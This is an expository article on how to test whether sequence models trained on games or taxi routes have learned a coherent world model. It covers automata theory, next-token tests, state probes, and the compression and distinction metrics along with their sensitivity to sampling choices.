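# Measuring the coherence of world models implicit in generative sequence models

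## Sequence models, finite-state worlds and the usual checks

A sequence model, such as a language model, is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, chess moves or driving directions, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The sequences often come from a domain with fixed rules, like a street network or a board game, and a model can continue them well even if it hasn't learned those rules. Researchers use the term "world model" for the domain's states and transition rules, as far as the sequence model's behaviour or internals reflect them. A world model is coherent to the degree that the sequence model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they lead to different states.

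Good prediction is weak evidence of a coherent world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained sequence models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips through Manhattan, and the turn that each model ranked highest was legal nearly 100% of the time. Yet when they reconstructed the street map implied by one model's routes, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined that model's internals and dispute that it lacks a faithful map. Good prediction is weak evidence partly because a model can choose legal turns nearly every time without having the right map. Explaining how wrong its map can be takes a little automata theory.

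### Predicting the next token

The model learns to predict one token at a time. It receives the sequence so far, called a prefix (a possible continuation is called a suffix), and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the taxi data, each sequence lists an origin and a destination, then compass directions, then an end token. The data include no map. To generate a route, one gives the trained model an origin and a destination, picks a next token using the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

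During training, the only sign of which tokens are illegal is that they never occur in the data. Legal but terrible chess moves hardly ever occur in good games either. A model trained on such games therefore gets little help in telling illegal moves from bad ones, as Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

### A corridor as a world

Comparing a model with the true world requires an exact description of that world. Vafa and colleagues describe it as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite set of states and rules that determine which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each allowed token leads to.

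Take three rooms in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3. A walker starts in room 1. The token L moves the walker one room left, and R moves the walker one room right. Room 1 has no door on its left and room 3 has none on its right, so L from room 1 and R from room 3 lead to a reject state with no way out.

| Current room | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | reject |

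A DFA is a tuple $W = (Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. In our example, $Q$ contains the three rooms and the reject state, $\Sigma$ contains the tokens L and R, the transition function $\delta$ is the table above, the start state $q_0$ is room 1, and the accepting states $F$ are all but reject.

A sequence is valid if following it from the start never reaches the reject state. RRL is valid and ends in room 2. RRR is invalid because the third R runs into a wall. The set of all valid sequences is the language of the world. Of the sixteen possible four-token sequences, the corridor's language contains only RLRL, RLRR, RRLL and RRLR. $L^W(q)$ denotes the set of suffixes that are valid from a particular state $q$. Every valid suffix from room 1 begins with R, while those from room 2 can begin with either token.

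The state is everything about the past that affects which continuations are valid. The walks RL and RRLL both end in room 1, so they allow the same continuations. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, makes this notion of state precise. For a taxi, the state includes the destination as well as the current intersection, since the end token is legal only on arrival. The Manhattan graph has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million pairs of intersection and destination. In chess, the state includes castling rights as well as the placement of the pieces, because a king that has moved and come back may no longer castle.

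### What it takes to recover a world

A model recovers a DFA when, after every valid prefix, the suffixes it can generate are exactly the valid ones. Write $m(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives token $a$ after prefix $s$, and $L^m(s)$ for the set of suffixes in which every token has positive probability given all that precedes it. Vafa and colleagues then require

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every } q \in F \text{ and every prefix } s \text{ leading to } q.$$

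The sizes of the probabilities don't matter. After the prefix R, a model that gives L 99% and R 1% does as well as one that gives each 50%. Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so experimenters set a small acceptance threshold and count only the tokens above it.

This condition covers suffixes of every length, but it is equivalent to a condition on single tokens, exact next-token prediction. This means that after every valid prefix, the model gives positive probability to exactly those tokens that do not lead to the reject state.

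If the model's suffixes match the valid ones after every prefix, then its suffixes of length one, which are the next tokens, match too. For the converse, suppose the model's next-token sets are right after every valid prefix. Each token in a valid suffix is legal where it occurs, so the model gives each one positive probability and can generate the whole suffix. In an invalid suffix, some token is the first to reach the reject state. Everything before that token is valid, so the model's next-token set at that point is right and excludes the token, which means the model cannot generate the suffix. In the corridor, the sequence RRR becomes invalid at its third token, where a model with the right sets gives R zero probability.

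Predicting exactly the right set of next tokens after every valid prefix is therefore enough for recovery. However, the argument gives no guarantee for a model that makes even occasional small errors.

Training on samples also cannot guarantee perfect recovery. Recovery requires that the model never produce an invalid continuation after a valid prefix, a property known as soundness, and that it never leave out a valid one. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can learn from samples to meet both requirements in general, even for languages that a DFA can describe. In the corridor example, no finite record of walks can rule out a fourth room that no walker happened to enter. Soundness alone remains possible in theory, under reasonable assumptions. Any practical test therefore has to measure how far a model falls short, and the measures in common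 use before 2024 came from board games.

### The next-token test

Board games suit this work because a short program can compute the true state after any sequence of moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a GPT-2-style model on 200,000 chess games, written only as moves. Their notation gives a move's starting square and then its ending square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. An experimenter can therefore give the model a game so far, followed by "f1", and check whether it predicts a square that the piece on f1 can reach. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts g1, the next square along the same row, it has apparently lost track of which piece is on f1, because bishops move only diagonally.

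They tested this on 1,000 prefixes, each 51 to 100 moves long and absent from the training data. Given the starting square of the move the player actually made, the model ranked a legal ending square first 97.7% of the time.

The next-token test measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal. It requires only the model's outputs and the rules of the world. A single illegal top prediction after a valid prefix shows that the model has not recovered the world. Success is harder to interpret, because the test checks only one token after each prefix, while recovery concerns the whole set of legal next tokens.

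Toshniwal and colleagues measured part of that gap themselves. If a piece had five legal ending squares, for example, they took the model's top five predictions and counted how many were legal. On this stricter measure, the score fell from 97.7% to 85.6%. The top prediction was also legal less often, 91.9% of the time, when they prompted the model with any movable piece instead of the one the player had moved. They attributed the shortfall to training on real games, in which players choose meaningful moves.

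A starker example in the corridor is a model that predicts R at the start and then always predicts the reverse of the last token. After an R the walker is in room 2 or room 3, and L is legal in both. After an L the walker is in room 1 or room 2, and R is legal in both. The model therefore scores 100% on the next-token test, and under greedy decoding it is even sound, yet it doesn't track the room. It treats the prefixes R and RR identically, although they lead to different rooms. It also can't generate RR, so the sequences it generates never reach room 3.

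Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran the next-token test on Othello. Players of Othello take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. The model, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

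Memorised games could explain such figures. To check, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out plain recall of whole games but doesn't show what the network computes instead.

### The state probe

Li and colleagues examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A state probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the current state from those activations. For Othello, the probe takes the activation vector $x$ at some layer after a sequence of moves and classifies each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights; a nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer. The correct labels come from applying the game's rules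 to the moves, and the network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

On the random-game version, linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, while the nonlinear probe got down to 1.7%. The 1.7% is meaningful because the same kind of nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 25% on a randomly initialised network. Random activations still contain some information about the input moves, enough for a probe to classify three-quarters of the squares correctly, so 75% accuracy on a trained network would have meant almost nothing. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, reported that linear representations do exist.

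Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and other precautions. For instance, a flexible probe may memorise its training data, and one remedy is to train it on scrambled labels as well and compare the two scores.

Even a valid high probe score shows only that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use. To test whether Othello-GPT uses the information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the activations were left alone. On boards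 that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses the information the probe reads. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, similarly used linear probes and interventions to find and edit a board state in a chess model.

The result does not hold for every model. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board states they extracted had no causal role in next-token prediction. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used probes to decode nesting depth from small networks trained on balanced brackets. Deleting the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching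 opener reduced accuracy on long-distance matches by 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that depth information helps to steer that attention, so the networks may still use it. A probe score alone would not have revealed which signal mattered.

### Outputs and internals

The next-token test is a behavioural test that uses only the model's predictions for given prefixes, so it works on any architecture and on commercial models that can only be queried. A state probe needs access to the model's activations, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand what the state consists of and which layer to read.

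Researchers also disagree about which kind of evidence settles the matter. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by a model's outputs alone. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by the network's internals. They require that a simple function, such as a linear one, map the network's activations to a description of the world's state, and that no equally simple function of the raw input can do the same. They give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. A table listing the legal moves after every possible sequence would fully satisfy a purely behavioural definition.

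In the taxi models, by contrast, a linear probe identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time. The model behind the impossible map passed both of the usual checks, with a probe accuracy of 99%.

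## Defining the compression and distinction tests

The taxi model scored well on both the next-token test and the state probe, so Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that compare the suffixes a model accepts after two different prefixes. In the compression test, the prefixes lead to the same state, and the model should accept the same suffixes after both. In the distinction test, they lead to different states, and the model should accept certain suffixes after one prefix and reject them after the other. Both tests use whole suffixes because single tokens can carry almost no information about the state, as happens in some games.

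### Cumulative Connect-4

In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with seven columns of height $n$. Each disc falls to the lowest free place in its column. Play continues until the grid is full, after $7n$ moves, even if a player gets four in a row. Each token is a number from 1 to 7 that names a column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Disc colours don't affect which moves are legal, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

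Consider a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 after every prefix. It ignores its input, so it has no information about the board. Yet as long as no column is full, all seven moves are legal and the model's set of next tokens is exactly right. Each column can hold from 0 to $n$ discs, which makes $(n+1)^7$ states, and $n^7$ of them have no full column. The model is therefore exactly right in a share of states equal to

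$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

For $n = 6$, the height of an ordinary Connect-4 grid, this is about 34%. For $n = 1000$ it is 99.3%.

The next-token test is even more lenient because it requires only one legal token. If an experimenter breaks the model's seven-way tie at random, the chosen column has room in $n/(n+1)$ of all states, which is 86% for $n = 6$ and 99.9% for $n = 1000$. The same model scores higher on a taller grid because each column is full in a smaller share of states.

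When $n = 1000$, this model's next-token predictions are inexact in only 0.7% of states, even though the model has recovered nothing about the world.

Some differences between states appear only with longer suffixes. When $n = 6$, all 16,807 possible sequences of five moves are legal both from an empty grid and from a grid with one disc in column 1. Of the 117,649 sequences of six moves, only 111111 is legal from the empty grid and illegal from the other. To find out whether a model treats these two grids differently, an experimenter has to test that six-move sequence.

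### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

The Myhill-Nerode theorem explains why some such suffix always exists. It starts from a definition of equivalence that mentions only continuations. Two prefixes $s$ and $t$ are equivalent under a language $\mathcal{L}$ if no suffix separates them:

$$s \equiv t \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \text{for every suffix } x,\ \ sx \in \mathcal{L} \iff tx \in \mathcal{L}.$$

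The empty suffix counts, so a valid sequence is never equivalent to an invalid one. The relation divides all sequences into classes of equivalent sequences.

By the theorem, a DFA can describe $\mathcal{L}$ if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest DFA that describes $\mathcal{L}$ then has exactly one state for each class. It follows that any two distinct accepting states of that smallest DFA have different sets of valid suffixes:

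$$q_1 \neq q_2 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad L^W(q_1) \neq L^W(q_2).$$

For the proof, suppose a DFA is in the same state after $s$ and after $t$. Any suffix then takes it to the same state from both, so $s$ and $t$ are equivalent. There are therefore at most as many classes as states. For the other direction, if there are finitely many classes, we can build a DFA whose states are the classes. The token $a$ leads from the class of $s$ to the class of $sa$. This rule is unambiguous because adding the same token to two equivalent prefixes keeps them equivalent.

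Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, published a version of the theorem by John Myhill and a simplified form of one by Anil Nerode. They credited Nerode with the point about the smallest number of states. Myhill's version uses a stricter equivalence that also varies what comes before the prefix, so it can produce far more classes. Rabin and Scott treated an automaton as a black box that gives a yes or no for each sequence, and the compression and distinction tests treat a sequence model in much the same way.

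The corridor has four classes: walks that end in room 1, walks that end in room 2, walks that end in room 3, and walks that run into a wall. Some languages have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of sequences with some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s again. The prefixes 000 and 00000 belong to different classes because adding 1000 makes a valid sequence from the first but not from the second. Any two prefixes with different numbers of 0s belong to different classes for the same reason, so no DFA can describe this language.

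The theorem does not limit the length of the separating suffix, but other results do. If two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states accept different languages, they disagree on some sequence of at most $m+n-2$ tokens, and *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat et al., 2011) notes that this bound is the best possible. One can apply the bound to two states of a single world by starting a copy of its DFA from each state. The bound grows with the number of states, and no fixed suffix length is enough for every DFA.

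Distinct states are guaranteed to have different valid suffixes only in the smallest DFA. If the taxi world had a separate final state for every destination, no model could be expected to tell those states apart. Nothing can follow the end token, so none of them would have any valid suffixes. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by using one end state for all completed trips.

### Interior and boundary

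For a pair of states $q_1$ and $q_2$, the Myhill-Nerode interior is the set of suffixes that are valid from both:

$$\mathrm{MNI}^W(q_1, q_2) = L^W(q_1) \cap L^W(q_2).$$

A suffix belongs to the Myhill-Nerode boundary if it is valid from $q_1$, invalid from $q_2$, and minimal:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1, q_2) = \{a_1 \ldots a_k \mid\ & a_1 \ldots a_k \in L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2) \text{ and}\\ & a_1 \ldots a_j \in \mathrm{MNI}^W(q_1, q_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}.\end{aligned}$$

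A suffix is minimal if it no longer separates the two states once its last token is removed. Boundary suffixes can still differ in length. For example, the boundary between the empty grid and the grid with one disc in column 1 contains both 111111 and 2111111, since the longer suffix also becomes illegal from the second grid only at its last move.

The boundary between two states depends on their order. Any moves that fit into the grid with one disc also fit into the empty grid, so the boundary of suffixes valid only from the fuller grid is empty. Vafa and colleagues write that two distinct states must have a true boundary, but the theorem guarantees only that the boundary is nonempty in at least one of the two orders.

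In the corridor, every ordered pair of rooms has a boundary:

| Valid from | Invalid from | Shortest suffix in the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 3 | R |
| Room 3 | Room 1 | L |
| Room 1 | Room 2 | RR |
| Room 2 | Room 1 | L |
| Room 2 | Room 3 | R |
| Room 3 | Room 2 | LL |

Rooms 1 and 2 show why the suffix length needed to distinguish two rooms can depend on the direction of comparison. The suffix L is valid from room 2 but not from room 1, so one token is enough to find a suffix that only room 2 allows. Finding one that only room 1 allows takes two tokens, because the only legal move from room 1 is R, which is also legal from room 2. After that move, a walker who started in room 1 is in room 2 and can go right again, while a walker who started in room 2 is in room 3 and faces a wall. The suffix RR is therefore valid only from room 1.

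That boundary contains infinitely many suffixes besides RR. If both walkers go right and then left, they are back where they started, so RLRR, RLRLRR and so on are in the boundary too. To compute a ratio over such a set, experimenters have to limit the length of the suffixes.

### Boundary precision and recall

A model implies boundaries of its own. Write $s_1$ for a prefix that leads to $q_1$ and $s_2$ for a prefix that leads to $q_2$. As before, $L^m(s)$ is the set of suffixes that the model accepts after $s$. Vafa and colleagues define the model's boundary by replacing the valid suffixes with the accepted ones:

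$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1, s_2) = \{x_1 \ldots x_k \mid\ & x_1 \ldots x_k \in L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2) \text{ and}\\ & x_1 \ldots x_j \in L^m(s_1) \cap L^m(s_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}.\end{aligned}$$

The true boundary is defined for a pair of states, but the model's boundary is defined for a pair of prefixes because the model may behave differently after different prefixes that lead to the same state.

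Let $B^W$ be the true boundary and $B^m$ the model's boundary. Let $D^W$ be the set of all suffixes, minimal or not, that are valid from $q_1$ and invalid from $q_2$, and let $D^m$ be the set of all suffixes that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$.

Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, by accepting a suffix after $s_1$ and rejecting it after $s_2$:

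$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap D^m|}{|B^W|}.$$

Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct, meaning that the suffix really is valid from $q_1$ and invalid from $q_2$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap D^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

Neither number depends on the size of the interior. The thousands of move sequences that are legal from both Connect-4 grids inflate a next-token score but don't count in either fraction. The model that always treats all seven columns as legal accepts the same suffixes after every prefix, so $D^m$ is empty and recall is 0 whenever the true boundary is nonempty.

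A model can have perfect recall even if it distinguishes two states for the wrong reason. Suppose a model of the corridor accepts RR after a prefix that leads to room 1, but wrongly rejects any R after a prefix that leads to room 2. With suffixes of up to two tokens, the true boundary for what is legal only from room 1 is RR. The model accepts RR after the first prefix and rejects it after the second, so its recall is 1. But the model's boundary contains R, which is legal from both rooms, and its precision is 0.

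### The two tests

For the compression test, the experimenter picks a state at random and two different prefixes that lead to it. For a taxi, these could be two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. Because both prefixes lead to the same state ($q_1 = q_2$), no suffix is valid after one and invalid after the other, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would then be zero divided by zero, so the compression test reports only precision.

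That precision is always 0 or 1. If the model's boundary contains any suffixes, they are all wrong and precision is 0. If the boundary is correctly empty, the formula again gives zero over zero, and Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1. They average the results over pairs of prefixes for each state, and then over states. A later paper on a new training method, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), describes the score as the percentage of cases in which the model produces identical continuations.

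For the distinction test, the experimenter picks two different states and a prefix that leads to each. Unlike in the compression test, there are real differences to find, and the test reports both precision and recall, averaged over many pairs of states.

A model that has recovered the world's true structure scores 1 on every metric. It accepts exactly the valid suffixes after every prefix, so its boundaries match the true boundaries.

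### The tests on a last-token model

The corridor is small enough to work through both tests by hand. In this example, the model's probabilities depend only on the last token. It gives R a probability of 1 at the start and after any L. After any R, it gives L a probability of 0.6 and R a probability of 0.4. If we count every token with positive probability as accepted, the model behaves as follows after five prefixes.

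| Prefix | Room | Legal next tokens | Accepted next tokens | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | R | R | R |
| RL | 1 | R | R | R |
| RLR | 2 | L, R | L, R | L |
| RRL | 2 | L, R | R | R |
| RR | 3 | L | L, R | L |

After the first move, the model's top prediction is always the reverse of the last token, as in the earlier corridor model. This prediction is legal after every valid prefix, so the model scores 100% on the next-token test, even though it accepts an illegal R after RR and rejects a legal L after RRL.

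For the compression test in room 2, take the prefixes RLR and RRL. The model accepts the suffix L after RLR, which ends in R, and rejects it after RRL, which ends in L. If the two prefixes continue with R instead, both then end in R and the model treats them identically from there on. The model's boundary is therefore

$$\mathrm{MNB}^m(\mathrm{RLR}, \mathrm{RRL}) = \{\mathrm{L}\}.$$

The true boundary is empty, so precision is 0/1 = 0 and the model fails.

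With the prefixes in the opposite order, the same model passes. Every suffix it accepts after RRL begins with R, and it also accepts all of those suffixes after RLR, so the boundary is empty and precision is 1. The result also depends on the room, because only room 2 has entrances on both sides. Every walk into room 1 ends in L and every walk into room 3 ends in R, so the model passes in those rooms whichever prefixes one picks. The empty prefix is no exception, since the model gives the same probabilities at the start as after an L.

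For the distinction test on rooms 1 and 3, take the prefixes RL and RR. The suffix R is the whole of the true boundary for what room 1 alone allows. The model accepts R after RL, but it also accepts R after RR, and recall is

$$\frac{|\{\mathrm{R}\} \cap \varnothing|}{|\{\mathrm{R}\}|} = 0.$$

The model's boundary is empty in this order, so precision is undefined. The rule that sets precision to 1 applies only when the boundary is correctly empty, and here it should contain R.

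In the other order, the true boundary is the single suffix L, which only room 3 allows. The model accepts L after RR and rejects it after RL. Its boundary is also exactly L, so recall and precision are both 1. An experimenter who tested only this order would conclude that the model separates the two rooms perfectly.

The model is worse at distinguishing room 1 from room 2. It correctly accepts RR after RL, which leads to room 1, but also accepts it after RLR and RRL, which lead to room 2. It makes the same mistake with RLRR and every longer suffix in that boundary, so its recall for suffixes allowed in room 1 but not room 2 is 0 at any length limit. For suffixes allowed in room 2 but not room 1, recall depends on which prefix represents room 2. With suffixes of up to two tokens, the true boundary is just L. If RLR represents room 2, the model accepts L there and rejects it after RL, so recall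 is 1. If RRL represents room 2, the model rejects L after both prefixes, so recall is 0. The inconsistency within room 2 that the compression test found therefore also makes the distinction scores vary, which is one reason to average over many prefixes.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

A model that merges distinct states easily passes the compression test. The Connect-4 model that always treats all seven columns as legal accepts the same suffixes after every prefix, including any two prefixes that lead to the same grid. Its compression precision is therefore 1 for every state, even though its distinction recall is 0.

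A model can also make the opposite error and split a state. Suppose a model follows the corridor's rules except that it never accepts two Ls in a row. It accepts only R in room 1 and only L in room 3, so it distinguishes those rooms with perfect precision and recall for any choice of prefixes. In room 2, however, it accepts L after RLR and rejects it after RRL, so it fails the compression test on the same pair of prefixes as the last-token model.

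A thorough distinction test would also have exposed this fault, because the suffix LL is needed to distinguish room 3 from room 2, and this model never accepts it. In a larger world, such a fault may affect only a few of the boundary suffixes tested. Distinction scores give partial credit, so a model that gets 99 of 100 boundary suffixes right for a pair has a recall of 0.99. But in the compression test, a single suffix that the model accepts after one prefix and rejects after the other reduces the pair's score to 0. The two scores can differ widely, as in the taxi model trained on random routes, which has a distinction recall of 1.00 and a compression precision of 0.50.

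A model makes a compression error when two prefixes lead to the same state but the model accepts different suffixes after them. Vafa and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise that the prefixes lead to the same state, but the definition is weaker, because the accepted suffixes may differ only many tokens after the prefixes end. Even in pairs that failed the test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the taxi model's activations at the end of both prefixes.

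Both tests also miss any error that the model makes after every prefix, because they compare its behaviour after one prefix with its behaviour after another. Suppose the corridor has a third token, J, which is illegal in every room. A model follows the rules exactly, except that it gives J a probability of 5% after every valid prefix and predicts only more Js after a J. The model accepts J after every valid prefix, and only more Js after that, so J is never the first token that it accepts after one prefix but not after another. No suffix in the model's boundaries therefore contains J. The boundaries are all correct, and the model scores 1 on compression precision, distinction precision and distinction recall. It also scores 100% on the next-token test, because J is never its top prediction after a valid prefix. Yet one in twenty of the tokens it generates from a valid position is illegal.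 Catching this error requires comparing the full set of next tokens that the model accepts with the set of legal ones.

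## Estimating the two scores on a trained model

Both definitions refer to every suffix a model accepts, and nobody can list all of those for a trained network. The Manhattan graph has 9,846 street segments leading out of 4,580 intersections, or about 2.15 exits per intersection. A typical intersection therefore has roughly 46 legal routes of five moves leading from it, but about nine billion of thirty moves. Finding the model's boundary exactly would require running the network along all of them, and along any illegal routes it might accept. Vafa and colleagues instead estimate the scores from random samples, and several of their sampling choices affect the result.

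### Choosing states and prefixes

The compression test on taxi routes needs two prefixes that lead to the same state. To generate them, the experimenter draws a state and a length at random, then walks that many steps backwards from the state's intersection, choosing at random among the streets that lead into each intersection. Reversed, this walk gives the first prefix, a legal route that ends at the chosen intersection. A second backward walk of the same length gives the other prefix. Forward walks would be wasteful because two of them would rarely end at the same place.

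The prefixes' equal lengths matter because each route in the random-walk training data has a length drawn uniformly between 3 and 100, so the number of moves already made affects how soon the route is likely to end. Even a perfect predictor of the data would therefore give different probabilities after prefixes of different lengths.

Each prefix must be short enough for the taxi to reach its destination in under 100 moves, because the models were not trained on longer routes. The model must also give every token in the prefix a probability above the acceptance threshold, so the test leaves out routes that are very unlikely under the model.

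Othello has too many boards to sample uniformly, so Vafa and colleagues simulate 1,000 random games and sample from the boards that at least two different games reach. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards are probably early positions.

For the distinction test, the experimenter draws both states at random. Two random taxi states share an intersection only about once in 4,580 draws, so nearly all of the 1,000 pairs used to compute each published taxi score involve different intersections, usually far apart. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model can distinguish neighbouring intersections, or two destinations for a taxi at the same intersection.

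### Sampling and scoring suffixes

In their main results, Vafa and colleagues use an acceptance threshold of $\epsilon = 0.01$.

For the compression test, the model generates 30 complete continuations after the first prefix, using only accepted tokens. The experimenter then places each continuation after the second prefix and checks whether every token, including the end token, again has a probability above 0.01. The pair scores 1 if every token in all 30 continuations passes, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over pairs and states.

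This procedure gives an upper bound on compression precision, because the sample may miss a suffix on which the two prefixes disagree, but any disagreement it contains is real. It also checks only one direction, so it misses suffixes that the model accepts after the second prefix but not after the first.

The distinction test requires estimating both boundaries. To estimate the true boundary, the experimenter uses the map to go through all continuations of five tokens and keeps those that are boundary suffixes. The experimenter then computes recall by checking each of these suffixes with the model after both prefixes. Vafa and colleagues report similar results with limits above five.

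To find suffixes in the model's boundary, the experimenter again has the model generate 30 continuations of the first prefix. If the model rejects a continuation after the second prefix, the part up to and including the first rejected token is a suffix in the model's boundary. Checking these suffixes against the map gives precision.

Sometimes the model accepts all 30 continuations after both prefixes even though the states differ. Its sampled boundary is then empty and precision is undefined. The paper gives no rule for scoring such pairs, and the choice of rule can change the result a lot. If 40 of 100 pairs have an empty model boundary and the other 60 have perfect precision, the overall precision is 1.00 if the experimenter drops the 40 pairs and 0.60 if the experimenter scores them as 0. Recall avoids this problem because its denominator is the true boundary, so distinction precision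 is best read together with recall.

### One rejected token fails the pair

The all-or-nothing rule makes compression a severe test. Suppose that each of the 30 continuations has 30 tokens, and that each token independently has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold after the second prefix. The pair passes only if all 900 tokens clear it:

$$0.999^{30 \times 30} = 0.999^{900} \approx 0.41.$$

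A model whose predictions are consistent with each other on 99.9% of tokens would get a compression score of about 0.41, lower than the random-walk taxi model's 0.50.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same taxi benchmark and the same name for the score, but defines the score as the fraction of continuations that clear the threshold. Scores under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. In the example, a single continuation passes with probability $0.999^{30} \approx 0.97$, so the same model would score about 0.97 under this definition instead of 0.41.

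Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk model's compression score fell from 100% with one-token suffixes to 50% with full-length suffixes. They present this as a reason to use long suffixes, and it does show that single tokens miss most of the disagreements. But the drop alone is poor evidence of a badly wrong map, because a model with rare, scattered errors would show a similar drop. In the example, the score would be 0.97 with one-token suffixes and 0.41 with suffixes of 30 tokens.

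The number of continuations matters for the same reason. The model in the example would score 0.74 with 10 continuations, 0.55 with 20 and 0.41 with 30. Vafa and colleagues checked this on the taxi model trained on shortest paths, whose score went from 0.14 to 0.12 to 0.10, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. They conclude that the number of continuations makes little difference. But that model already failed most pairs with 10 continuations, so its score had little room to fall. The random-walk model passes about half of its pairs, so its score could be more sensitive to the number of continuations.

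Real errors are not independent, and measurements by Beckmann and colleagues suggest how much this matters. At each of 60 intersections, they kept two 12-move prefixes fixed and changed only the destination. More distant destinations led to more illegal moves and, mostly, to longer continuations. The fourth column below shows the same formula applied to their figures, as if every illegal move were an independent failure.

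| Moves to destination | Median continuation, in moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Pairs passing if errors were independent | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 97% | 98% |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 88% | 100% |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 81% | 93% |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 56% | 82% |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 5% | 70% |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | under 1% | 40% |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | under 1% | 17% |

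For distant destinations, far more pairs passed than the formula predicts. The errors may cluster in certain pairs and leave the others with none. A pair also passes if the model accepts the same illegal move after both prefixes, so an illegal move is not necessarily a compression error. The independence assumption is clearly too pessimistic for this model, but the model's score still ranged from 17% to 100% depending only on the taxi's destination.

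A compression score therefore depends on the mix of destinations in the sample. When Beckmann and colleagues reran the original code on the random-walk model, they got 0.524, close to the published 0.50, but in a supplementary run only 52 of 146 pairs (36%) passed. Scores for the same method can also differ between papers, so a difference of a few hundredths between two papers means very little. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a compression score of 0.71 for its training method, while Beckmann and colleagues got 0.556 when they ran the original benchmark code on the released model.

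### What counts as accepted

Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds and with two other acceptance rules. Under the top-$k$ rule, the model accepts its $k$ most probable tokens. Under the top-$p$ rule, it accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. These are the results for the random-walk taxi model, from smaller samples with standard errors of up to 0.08:

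| Acceptance rule | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability above 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Probability above 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Top 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Top 2 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Top 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Top-$p$, $p = 0.90$ | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
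| Top-$p$, $p = 0.99$ | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-$p$, $p = 0.999$ | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

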